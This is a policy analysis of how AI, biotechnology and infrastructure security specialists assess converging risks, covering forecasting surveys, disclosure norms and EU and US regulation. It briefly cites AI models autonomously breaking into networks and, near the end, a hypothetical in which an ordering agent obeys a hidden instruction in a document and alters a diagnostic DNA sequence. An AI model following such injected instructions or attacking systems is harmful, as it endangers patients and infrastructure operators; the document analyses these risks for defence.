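The engineer's report is wrong, though a reasonable guess. The other three are correct, but they omit the most urgent fact, which is that the intruder already had access when the factory made two earlier batches that are now in the warehouse awaiting delivery. Someone has to compare the analyst's date with the engineer's production calendar to notice this. The four need to agree quickly to hold those two batches, but they can decide later whether to call the event a cyberattack or a quality failure.

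Real investigators face the same difficulty. At the smaller Polish heat and power plant that attackers hit in December 2025, staff at first blamed a contractor's maintenance work, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to establish what had happened.

### Words that change meaning between fields

If the analyst emails the others that the incident is "contained", she means the intruder can no longer spread through the network. A biosafety officer uses the word for physical barriers that keep organisms in, and an AI evaluator may use it for limits on what an AI agent can reach. American genetic research also has formal containment levels, which don't apply to a false acidity reading. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* explains that reviewers assign these levels largely according to which organism a genetic sequence comes from.

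The terms "safety" and "security" cause more confusion. The UK's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but kept the abbreviation AISI. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) uses the change to show that the terms differ in meaning. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. Chinese engineers have long used one word, *anquan*, for both, and Zhao proposes a separate word for security.

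Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then installs a false update that changes how the car detects objects. This security failure invalidates the safety claim, but reviewers who treat safety and security as one kind of problem may check only the list of hazards and not ask who can install updates. The vaccine factory has the same weakness if its quality reviewers assume that the data are genuine.

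Zhao gives examples like this one but no count of real mistakes. Having separate words for "safety" and "security" doesn't solve the problem either. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that technical and policy specialists writing about AI often use the two interchangeably.

Even if all four specialists rate the event "high risk", they may mean different things by "risk". An international safety standard that Zhao cites defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which suits the plant engineer. The biosafety officer may be thinking of an organism's official risk group. The analyst also considers threats and vulnerabilities, while the AI evaluator often reports what a model can do, whether or not anyone is likely to misuse it.

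Differences in vocabulary can be overemphasized, because people can ask one another what they mean. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. A standard set of terms ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance, while sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance. That order makes sense for a factory investigating an intrusion, where the date of the intruder's first login matters more than an agreed definition of "incident".

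### Publishing flaws or keeping them quiet

Researchers who find a flaw in software often tell its maker privately, then publish the details after about 90 days. Many biosecurity specialists instead discourage people from looking for new dangers and keep quiet about those they find. *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (jefftk, 2023) attributes the difference to how easily the problems can be fixed. A software company can release a repair for its customers to install. Biology has no equivalent company, a specific remedy can take years, and a general one may not exist.

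Schneier (2012) argues in *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, by analogy with cryptography, that it is risky to rely on keeping research secret and that leaving technical details out of published papers is a poor protection. Cryptographers keep the key secret and assume that everyone will learn the design, because an owner can change a key easily but can't replace a design that everybody uses. The argument explains why secrecy may fail, but it doesn't establish that publication would do less harm, since people can't replace their immune systems.

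Biologists, however, disagree about how openly to share information. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects the views of 11 biosecurity experts, one of whom wants to share information more widely while another would publish only when absolutely necessary. jefftk describes an older culture within biology that is even more open than computing, because it developed when the main threats were natural and couldn't exploit published research. Biologists can also use the software method when someone can fix the flaw, as Microsoft's researchers did when they helped the makers of DNA screening software fix it before publishing their study.

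Industrial equipment fits neither habit well. Suppose the maker of the acidity instrument issues a patch, and the researcher who found the flaw publishes the details 90 days later. A factory that can stop for updates only once a year has about a 75% chance of still using the flawed version on the day of publication (275 ÷ 365). The analyst may consider 90 days generous, while the engineer wants a year and the biosafety officer would rather publish nothing.

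They could still agree to warn other owners of the instrument to compare its readings with a separate meter. The warning doesn't need to explain how the intruder altered the data.

### Hacking tests and laboratory trials

The specialists may also have read very different kinds of evidence. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated office network every time, while the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI for novices. Someone who compared these results might conclude that AI is a grave danger to computers but gives almost no help to novices in biology.

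The two studies measured different things. AISI tested what a model could do alone on a network with no security team. The biology trial measured how much older models helped people who already had internet access. AISI's test doesn't measure uplift because it had no comparison group of people attacking the same network without AI. The biology trial didn't test what a model could achieve by directing laboratory robots.

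Testers can easily repeat an exercise like AISI's whenever a new model appears, but the biology trial took eight weeks. This widens the gap between the two fields, because computer security specialists can draw on evidence about current models while biologists are still discussing last year's. A trial in which novices attacked a simulated network with and without AI would give both fields a common measure.

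Some ideas transfer between fields without a common measure. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues that biologists' decades of experience with research that could help or harm can guide tests of AI models. It recommends testing models before release, starting with abilities that could lead to large outbreaks. *Perspective*, a paper on what biological AI can learn from cybersecurity, recommends defences that assume an attacker has already got in. That is good advice for the vaccine factory, which could treat any single reading as possibly false. It is harder to apply to an outbreak, because public health officials can't isolate a town as easily as an analyst can disconnect a computer.

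### Why risk frameworks do not transfer

Specialists use risk assessment frameworks to decide what to look for and how to score it, so a framework built for one technology tends to leave out the others. In *Assessing the Risks Posed by the Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, O'Brien and Nelson (2020) argue that health security specialists are unlikely to understand the combined risk by examining either field alone. They evaluated three published frameworks by applying them to examples from AI and biotechnology, found both strengths and limitations, and proposed a hybrid framework.

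One reason specialists struggle to share an understanding of these risks is that uncertainties multiply as technologies merge. Suppose computer scientists think an attacker has a 20% to 80% chance of altering a laboratory's data unnoticed, and biologists think the altered data would then have a 10% to 40% chance of ruining the product. Each field's highest estimate is four times its lowest. The chance that both happen is between 2% and 32%, so the highest combined estimate is 16 times the lowest. A biologist who treated the computing step as certain would give a range of 10% to 40%, which is too high and, in relative terms, too narrow.

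A framework can also have no category for the new hazard. The American rules for genetic research infer risk largely from known organisms, but design software is not an organism, and its output may not resemble anything known. A framework for office computers might rate an intrusion by the number of machines reached, regardless of whether it ruined a vaccine or deleted a spreadsheet. A later review, *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, found that biosecurity frameworks vary greatly in the risks they cover and don't always involve people who understand AI algorithms.

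*The AI risk repository*, which combines many lists of AI risks, warns that partly overlapping frameworks can cause confusion and hide vulnerabilities, and a hybrid framework adds one more. Specialists may do better if they use a familiar framework and bring in one person from another field than if they adopt a new framework that nobody has practised using.

### AI security research and working plants

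Thapa and colleagues find a similar mismatch between AI security research and conditions in working infrastructure. Researchers usually run repeatable experiments on data they already have, while plants operate continuously, offer few chances for testing, mix old and new equipment, and often depend on a supplier's closed model.

The AI evaluator's figure of 92% comes from test files. At the factory, the supplier controls the model, and the engineer can't test it by falsifying live readings from a tank of vaccine. The figure also leaves out how long staff take to respond. A model that detects tampering in two seconds is little help if the night operator can't reach anyone with authority until morning.

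General advice such as "keep a human in charge" often fails because it doesn't specify when the operator should overrule the model or how to return to manual control. Thapa and colleagues add that rules on cybersecurity, safety, privacy and AI differ in their terms, the evidence they require and the responsibilities they assign. The supplier, the engineer and the security team could each believe that one of the others is responsible for switching off the model.

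Thapa and colleagues base this account on published sources and did not measure how often the mismatch causes a protection to fail. Simplified tests are also useful, because researchers could not repeat an experiment whose conditions changed with every shift, and few managers would spoil real vaccine to test an alarm. Booz Allen's laboratory, which had physical equipment but no customers depending on it, is a sensible compromise.

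### Incidents that few people can see

Each organisation sees too few incidents to learn much from its own. If 20 vaccine factories each have a 2% chance a year of someone altering their instrument data, a single factory can expect one such incident in 50 years, but the group can expect one every two and a half years. An engineer who has never seen a case will naturally suspect a faulty instrument, while an investigator with records from all 20 factories would know to check whether the data had been altered.

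Companies have reasons not to pool those records. A drug maker that reports a spoiled batch may alarm patients, attract lawsuits and help a competitor. Governments keep other evidence secret. Gekker and colleagues say that the US government generally identifies who carried out major cyber operations but finds it harder to produce proof that the public will believe. When agencies warned in August 2026 that AI had written scripts for attacking Siemens controllers, they published no evidence. People with security clearance may be able to judge that claim, but most engineers and biologists can't.

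Gekker and colleagues want the government to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies. This would help the companies but could widen the gap between them and a small utility whose staff have no clearance. Secrecy is useful because an intelligence agency that reveals how it watched one attacker may be unable to watch the next. An agency can often give infrastructure owners practical details, such as an address to block or a setting to check, without revealing its source. Those details help owners protect their equipment, but they don't help outsiders judge how much AI contributed to an attack.

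More records won't fully solve the problem, because the available cases are not a fair sample. AI's role in the Monterrey intrusion became known because a company happened to find the intruder's conversations with Claude. If no one finds such conversations, similar cases may appear not to have involved AI. Thapa and colleagues also note that public evidence is uneven across sectors.

### Careers, funding and regulators

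*Mapping the Cyberbiosecurity Enterprise* (Murch and DiEuliis, 2019) describes experts in cybersecurity and the life sciences as having "predominantly existed in silos". *A Call for Cooperation in a New Threat Landscape* (Richardson, Connell and colleagues, 2019) argues that people in a single sector lack the power to deal with problems between sectors and are less likely to cooperate on them. Both papers promote cyberbiosecurity as a discipline, so their writers had an interest in finding a gap for it to fill.

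Masisi, Atsama Amougou and colleagues (2026), in *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, report that African bodies govern AI and biotechnology separately. Their certification systems focus on physical containment and have no tier for auditing algorithmic design. An inspector could therefore approve a laboratory's doors and air filters without checking the software that determines what it grows.

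The timing of risk checks can also leave a gap. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, find that discussion of biological AI models concentrates on checks after training. They propose weighing the risks and benefits before development starts. They consider this realistic partly because academics build most of these models, and universities already have committees that review hazardous laboratory work.

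Those committees would need members who understand software, but a career across two fields can be hard to build. A computer scientist who spends a year learning how vaccine factories work may have little to show a computer science hiring committee. A funding panel of biologists may be unable to judge the computing half of a proposal, and a panel of computer scientists is just as likely to struggle with the biology half.

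The division between specialists is not complete. Corn's *What can cybersecurity learn from biosecurity?* describes how serving on a university's biosafety committee gave a computer security practitioner ideas for supporting research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that a roundtable in June 2025 brought together AI, biology and policy experts. Such contacts are valuable, but one meeting doesn't make anyone responsible for comparing dates when a batch fails. Separate regulators also have an advantage over a merged one, because each knows its subject well and the public can tell which of them neglected its duty.

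### How far the experts disagree

The best figures on disagreement between fields come from the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the results of the 153-person laboratory trial came out, it asked 77 people to predict how many novices would finish the core tasks. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

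| Group | Predicted success with the internet only | Predicted success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they expected AI to raise the success rate by only about a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The virologists thus overestimated the novices more than the superforecasters did, but overestimated AI's relative benefit less. Describing one group as "more worried about AI" would hide that difference.

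The groups were small, and none of the differences the institute tested between them was statistically significant, though their ranking was fairly stable when the institute resampled the data. The result is weak evidence that knowing a field and predicting the outcome of an experiment in it are different skills.

Individuals disagreed far more. The institute also asked how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose warn that people may overstate threats from AI and biology or fail to recognise them. With forecasts this far apart, some of these experts must be making one of these mistakes.

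An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Two experts could therefore disagree about today's danger simply because they differ on what today's models can do, and tests can help settle that question.

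Superforecasters and experts sometimes agree more than their reputations suggest. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, both groups considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The tournament took place before most of the AI progress that now worries biosecurity specialists.

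None of these surveys compared plant engineers with cybersecurity analysts, or either group with biologists, on the risk to a waterworks or a vaccine factory, so the disagreements that matter most to infrastructure remain largely unmeasured.

### Cooperation without a common theory

Specialists have often worked together without settling such disagreements. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison studied how physicists, engineers and instrument makers cooperated, for example on radar during World War II. He compared them to peoples who trade with each other. Traders can agree on an exchange even if they value the goods for different reasons, and they may develop a simplified language for the market while speaking their own at home. Galison called such a setting a trading zone.

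In 1989, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described a related idea, the "boundary object", which is something that several groups recognise as the same thing but use for their own purposes. They studied an early twentieth-century natural history museum in Berkeley, California. Its director wanted evidence for his theories, amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and trappers wanted money. They could still work together, partly because collectors recorded details of each animal on a standard form, including where and when they had caught it.

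At the vaccine factory, a one-page timeline could serve as a boundary object. The analyst enters the intruder's first login, and the engineer enters the dates of each batch. The biosafety officer marks the air pressure readings that she has not confirmed with a separate gauge. The AI evaluator marks the hours when nobody was watching the model's alarms. Anyone can then see, without learning cell biology or network security, that two batches in the warehouse were made during the three weeks the intruder had access.

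If the page had a box labelled "contained: yes or no", four people could tick it and mean different things. Dates and batch numbers are harder to misunderstand. Cooperation also depends on each side having a reason to exchange information. An AI evaluator who works for the model's supplier may be reluctant to record an alarm that reached nobody, since the factory could blame his employer for the loss.

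Zhao reports an engineering method that resembles a trading zone. Johnson and Kelly recommend that safety and security teams keep their own procedures and exchange specified information at set points. The factory could set one of these points just before a batch leaves the warehouse, when the analyst would have to confirm that nobody had tampered with its data.

### The case for keeping specialists apart

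Specialisation saves time. Four people can form six pairs, but 12 can form 66, so a growing team in which everyone briefs everyone else soon has little time for other work. Most instrument failures are also ordinary faults, so the factory could leave the engineer in charge of them and call the analyst only if a separate meter contradicts the recorded data.

A shared understanding can also be dangerous. A full account of the factory's weaknesses would list its poorly protected logins, its unwatched hours and the changes that ruin a batch. An intruder who stole it would gain the combined expertise of four specialists, which attackers have usually lacked. In an essay on hazardous information, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish consider the harms of both sharing and secrecy. The factory can avoid much of both because the timeline needs dates and batch numbers but no explanation of how to repeat the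 attack.

Shared errors are harder to prevent. The Forecasting Research Institute showed its forecasters the trial's results and one another's predictions. Of the 65 who then answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The estimates also moved much closer together. The forecasters may have learned from the trial or copied one another, but the survey can't show which because they saw both the results and the predictions. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their conclusions separately.

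If the engineer's email about a failed instrument reaches everyone on Friday morning, the others may interpret their own evidence to fit it. They could avoid this if each person wrote down a conclusion before reading anyone else's. The engineer would write that the instrument had failed, and the analyst would write that somebody had altered a file. That contradiction would be reason enough to hold the two batches in the warehouse.

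## Efforts to build joint assessment and joint rules

Governments, research centres and industry groups have tried to combine specialist knowledge through assessments that several fields share and rules that several sectors follow. Few of these efforts start from a combination of technologies, as the UK government's study of technology pairings did. Most deal with one technology or one sector at a time, and those that cover two fields tend not to trace the harm as far as a hospital or a waterworks.

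### Frameworks for AI and biotechnology

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, helped design the surveys that the Department of Homeland Security uses to inspect critical infrastructure. *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience* (Schabacker, Levy and colleagues, 2019) proposed adapting these surveys for biological laboratories. In one existing survey, an inspector visits a site and answers set questions about features such as fences, entry controls and security planning. The answers are combined into a score from 0 (low protection) to 100 (high), using weights agreed by experts from government and industry. A second survey assesses how well the site keeps its computer data secret, accurate and available.

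The new framework would combine both surveys with biosecurity. It would also record what a laboratory depends on and who depends on it, making it one of the few efforts to address such dependencies directly.

A weighted sum poorly represents links between the things it scores, though. Suppose a laboratory scores 90 for its locks, 90 for its handling of organisms and 21 for its computer security. With equal weights, its total is 67, the same as a laboratory that scores 67 on all three. But an intruder who can change the first laboratory's robot instructions over the internet doesn't have to get past the locks. Separate scores would show the weak computer security, but readers would also need to know that those computers run the robots to recognize this risk.

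The 2019 paper is a plan for a tool. It lists seven remaining steps, beginning with getting the different experts to work together. It omits biosecurity itself for lack of space. No finished version of the tool appears to be public, and no publicly known decision has depended on it.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, considered AI and biotechnology together from the start. In *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues (2024) offer a framework for evaluating AI tools that design or modify molecules and organisms, and use it to derive indicators, or signs that government analysts can watch for. As a hypothetical example, if users of a free design tool suddenly needed far fewer laboratory attempts to produce a working protein, analysts would have a reason to check who was using it.

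The framework covers how someone would create a harmful agent, but not how they would spread or use it. This limit keeps the task manageable but excludes drones, water systems and hospitals. The framework also describes AI as it was in early 2024, before the models in the two large novice trials existed. There is no public sign that any official has acted on the indicators.

### The International AI Safety Report

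Governments commissioned a regular scientific review of AI after a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats critical infrastructure mainly as a target of cyberattacks. Biological and chemical risks have their own section, and a separate box covers attacks on AI systems. The chapter on systemic risks is about jobs and human autonomy, so it doesn't examine how a failure might spread from power systems to water systems. The review covers only general-purpose AI, so it leaves out systems such as a small prediction model inside a pump controller.

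Within those limits, it is careful about causes. It cites an 87% rise in one year in industrial organisations being hit by ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. It judges that AI probably played a limited part in the rise and that other factors mattered more. Many accounts of AI and infrastructure report the rise without explaining its cause.

In February 2026 the review stated that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. That was out of date four months later, when an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

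It makes no policy recommendations, so it is difficult to trace a decision to it, but it does mention assessments that changed decisions. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests probably mattered because each company had to decide whether and how to release a model. No comparable decision depends on Argonne's framework or MITRE's indicators.

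### Sharing warnings and reporting dangerous abilities

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, collects reports of threats from organisations in one sector and sends warnings to its members. American electricity companies, hospitals and water utilities each have one. The electricity centre, E-ISAC, helped reconstruct the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. These centres mostly avoid politics. WaterISAC, the water centre, told members in *EPA Withdraws Interpretive Memorandum on PWS Cybersecurity* (2023) that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had dropped a security rule, and added that it took no position.

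Membership can cost money, and a utility with three workers has trouble sparing someone to read the alerts. Warnings also don't compel utilities to act. On April 7, EPA (2026) and three other US agencies warned water systems that hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting their control equipment. In July attackers still found more than 100 exposed systems. Other utilities may have heeded the warning, disconnected their controllers and escaped attack, but nobody has counted them.

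Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) are organised by sector, but attackers often get in through contractors that work across sectors. If attackers compromised a firm that maintains the controls at a waterworks, a hospital and a food plant, three centres could each receive one report and see no pattern. BIO-ISAC, which has served the biotechnology industry since 2021, is an exception because it focuses on the link between computers and biology. In November 2021 it warned drug makers about malicious software at biological manufacturing plants, though other researchers doubted that the software was as new as the centre had said.

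A 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of dual-use AI capabilities, modelled on the private reporting of software flaws, aims to address dangerous capabilities before anyone misuses them. A developer or outside researcher who discovered one would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to groups of agencies, each with a lead agency, that could prepare a defence.

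If tests before release showed that a model could find flaws in pump controllers, the coordinator could alert CISA, the EPA and the controllers' makers, who might use the same model to find and repair the flaws before attackers exploit them. A freely downloadable biological design tool would be harder to handle, because nobody can recall the copies. Agencies would have to follow the tool's progress and develop countermeasures over time.

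One coordinator could send the same report to specialists in several fields, which no ISAC is set up to do. But if each group of agencies handled one type of risk, a report about an ability that matters only in combination could still go to the wrong people. For example, a report that a model had become better at running laboratory robots might go to biologists but not to the officials responsible for hospital supplies.

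The proposal built partly on a requirement that AI developers report to the government, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. For software flaws, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the repair channel in the June 2026 executive order have since done part of what the proposal called for. There is no public evidence that the proposal led to either.

### European rules

The European Union adopted two complementary directives in December 2022. NIS2 sets computer security duties in 18 sectors, and the Critical Entities Resilience directive (CER) covers other threats to essential services, including sabotage, floods and public health emergencies. Member states have to write both into national law, and many are late. The deadline for NIS2 was October 17, 2024. The Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026) reports that the European Commission took Ireland,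 Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court over the delay on July 8, 2026. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* reports that states in this position usually avoid a fine by passing the law before the court rules. Ireland expects to finish by the end of 2026.

The Commission brought a similar case over CER against seven states on April 29, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU for failing to transpose*. One of them is Poland, where attackers had damaged control equipment at wind and solar farms four months earlier.

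CER comes closest to a rule about links. DLA Piper's *CER Directive enters a new phase as "critical entity" designation deadline arrives* (2026) explains that every four years each state must assess the risks to essential services, including dependencies between sectors and possible cascading failures. States had until July 17, 2026 to identify their critical entities, and have a month to notify each one. Most entities then have ten months to comply, so the deadline could be as late as mid-June 2027 for those identified on the last day. These entities must examine their own dependence on other sectors and report serious disruptions within 24 hours. CER has no minimum size, so a state can designate a small waterworks, which then automatically comes under NIS2 too. These duties apply whatever the cause of a disruption, but they don't specifically require anyone to examine how AI changes dependencies.

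A company may have to report the same incident to several authorities. The European Commission has proposed a single entry point for such reports, and in January 2026 it also proposed amendments meant to simplify NIS2 (European Commission, *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures*, 2026). It hopes for political agreement on the amendments by early 2027 (McDermott, *New EU cybersecurity package*, 2026).

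The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" AI, including some AI in infrastructure. Those duties were to begin on August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system on the market by then will be exempt unless its maker substantially modifies it, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

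The infrastructure category is narrow. The Commission's draft guidelines set three conditions, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The AI must be a safety component, meaning it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. It must help run a power, gas, heat or water supply, a road traffic system or digital infrastructure. The operator must also be a critical entity under CER, so the same product could face strict rules at one waterworks but not at another.

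An AI pressure sensor in a water system would count, but a model that forecasts electricity demand would not if other equipment handles safety. By the same reasoning, the small utility's pump-scheduling model would probably fall outside the rules, although false data could make it empty the tank. AI used only to detect hackers is also outside the category, as are hospitals and laboratories. AI in medical devices mostly comes under another part of the Act, which will apply from August 2028.

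### American water rules

US law requires much less of water utilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to electronic controls, and prepare an emergency plan. They certify their own assessments every five years. The imaginary utility, which serves 4,000 people, would be just large enough for these rules to apply. These steps are voluntary for the 81% of community systems below the limit. Even larger systems often do not comply. In 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic requirements.

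On March 3, 2023, the EPA issued a memorandum telling states to check the security of operational technology during their regular inspections of water systems. Opponents argued in court that the agency had exceeded its powers, and the court suspended the memorandum on July 12. The EPA withdrew it on October 11. Fox (2023), in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, gave the lawsuit as the reason and encouraged states to make the checks voluntarily. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reports that the EPA has since identified critical gaps in its legal powers. For example, wastewater systems don't have to assess their cybersecurity risks.

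Two Democratic senators introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act on August 10, 2026. According to *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026), the bill would let the EPA order utilities to fix weaknesses and would require evaluations at large ones. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion piece in CyberScoop, puts the proposed funding at $600 million a year. An equal split among the country's roughly 49,500 community water systems would give each about $12,000 a year, enough to replace some equipment but not to hire a specialist.

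Republicans and the industry have long resisted mandatory standards. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate environment committee, told Willson that utilities lack the capacity to meet the threat and need more resources. A broader water bill, S. 4949, takes that approach by offering grants, cybersecurity training and support for joining WaterISAC. It was still before Congress in late August.

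Several water associations want an independent body to write standards under the EPA's oversight, much as NERC does for electricity under a federal energy regulator. The Congressional Research Service points out that an attack on a transmission line could affect several states, whereas most water systems aren't connected to one another. The July attacks weaken that objection, since they reached unconnected systems in at least 12 states. All three approaches would make ordinary attacks harder, whether or not the attacker used AI. But the rules would apply only to water, so they wouldn't cover a contractor's customers in other sectors.

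### DNA orders, AI models and biological weapons

DNA screening rules apply where a digital design becomes physical material, so they cover a link between technologies, but they bind few buyers. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a new biotechnology law. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary.

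For AI models, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. A Lawfare analysis that October described the result as a licensing system in practice, because officials also used other powers. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, rather than the voluntary framework, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Thirty days is long enough to test a model on a simulated network but too short to repeat the eight-week laboratory trial of novices. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests assess models together with pumps and laboratories.

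The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has the widest reach of these rules. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents without a peaceful justification, and requires them to prohibit such work on their territory. The ban depends on purpose, so it covers an agent that AI designed or a robot made. But the treaty has no inspectors. Negotiations on a system for checking compliance collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In December 2022, member states set up a working group to take up the question again, which decides by consensus.

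### An altered order at a remote laboratory

In this scenario, a hospital group lets an AI agent order its infection tests. Each test contains pieces of DNA that match the germ it detects. A laboratory with 30 employees makes the tests, using robots that take orders over the internet. While updating an order, the agent reads a document with a hidden instruction and changes one of the DNA sequences. The new DNA is harmless, but it no longer matches the germ, so infected patients test negative.

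| Step | EU rules | US rules | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company releases the model behind the agent | AI Act duties for the most capable models | Voluntary early access for the government | How a hospital will use the agent |
| The hospital lets the agent place orders | NIS2 security duties | Security rules for patient data | Nobody has to approve changes to an order |
| The agent changes the sequence | None specific to this step | None specific to this step | The account is valid, so nothing looks wrong |
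| The laboratory accepts the order | NIS2 and CER, if the state has designated the laboratory | None specific to remote laboratories | A small laboratory may have no duties |
| A supplier screens the DNA | Proposed, not yet compulsory | Framework for federally funded buyers, under revision | The sequence is wrong but harmless |
| Robots make the tests and staff check them | Product rules for diagnostic tests | Product rules for diagnostic tests | The tests match the altered order |
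| The hospital tries out the new batch | Laboratory quality standards | Federal rules for clinical laboratories | A faulty comparison sample |
| Patients get wrong results | Reports to health regulators; NIS2 or CER reports if the disruption is serious | Reports to the medical device regulator | Nobody has to connect the reports |

The hospital and its supplier may face very different duties. *Annex I Sectors of high criticality* shows that NIS2 covers healthcare providers, medicine manufacturers and EU reference laboratories. Springlex's *Annex Sectors, subsectors and categories of entities* shows that CER also covers healthcare providers and reference laboratories. A company with 30 employees and modest sales is normally too small for NIS2, unless its government designates it under CER. NIS2 requires the hospital to consider its suppliers' security, but the hospital may do no more than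 send them a questionnaire about passwords. The Biological Weapons Convention is irrelevant here because nobody has made a weapon.

The main gap is at the third step. Existing checks cover whether the user has permission and whether the DNA is dangerous, and the altered order passes both. No rule requires anyone to check whether a person at the hospital wanted the change. The laboratory could close this gap by confirming every changed sequence with a named employee, through a channel the agent can't use. If it receives 200 orders a month and customers change one in twenty, it would make ten confirmations a month.

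An older rule unrelated to AI would probably catch the fault. American clinical laboratories generally have to try each new shipment of test materials on known positive and negative samples, and many European laboratories follow a similar standard. The altered test would miss the positive sample, and staff would reject the batch. This check fails if the same laboratory made the positive sample from the same altered sequence, because the test would then detect it. Buying the sample from a different supplier avoids this problem.

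If patients were harmed anyway, the hospital would report a faulty test, the laboratory might report nothing because its robots had followed the order, and the model's developer might never hear of the case.

### One body or stronger sector regulators

A single body for converging technologies could see the hospital's report and the agent's records together. It could also make better use of scarce experts. If each of the 16 US infrastructure sectors hired six AI specialists at $250,000 a year, the total would be $24 million annually, while a central team of 20 would cost $5 million. The EU has moved a little in this direction. Under the July 2026 amendments, its AI Office alone supervises AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, according to Orrick. However, the office covers only AI and wouldn't inspect a laboratory's robots.

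The United States has tried a joint body with narrower powers, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Its members came from government and industry, and it investigated major computer intrusions but could not issue rules. In 2024 it sharply criticised Microsoft's security, and within weeks the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. This shows that a joint investigation can influence a decision without regulatory power. A government can also end such work easily, as the Department of Homeland Security did when it dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

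Sector regulators know the equipment. A water inspector can tell whether a controller runs a town's only pump, which a central AI specialist probably couldn't. Regulators also already have inspectors and legal powers, whereas a new body would need a new law. The two EU directives suggest how long that can take, since some states had not adopted them in national law more than three years later. But using an existing regulator is quick only if its powers are clear. The EPA's memorandum was in effect for just over four months before the court suspended it.

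Expertise is a problem for both joint assessment and joint rules. The Congressional Research Service notes doubts about whether people who understand water systems also understand cybersecurity. It also warns that collecting information about utilities' weaknesses in one place could create a target for attackers. A single body covering water, hospitals and laboratories would hold information even more valuable to attackers, and one bad judgement by its staff could affect every sector it covers.

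Stronger sector regulators are the better choice for most of the work, because fixing the most common weaknesses, such as default passwords and exposed controllers, requires inspections and money more than a theory of convergence. But regulators that each oversee one sector would still miss the altered order, which involved a hospital, a laboratory and an AI developer. A small joint team could investigate the few incidents that cross sectors and leave rules and inspections to the regulators. The team would need the legal power to obtain all three organizations' records of the order, and it should delete them when the investigation ends.
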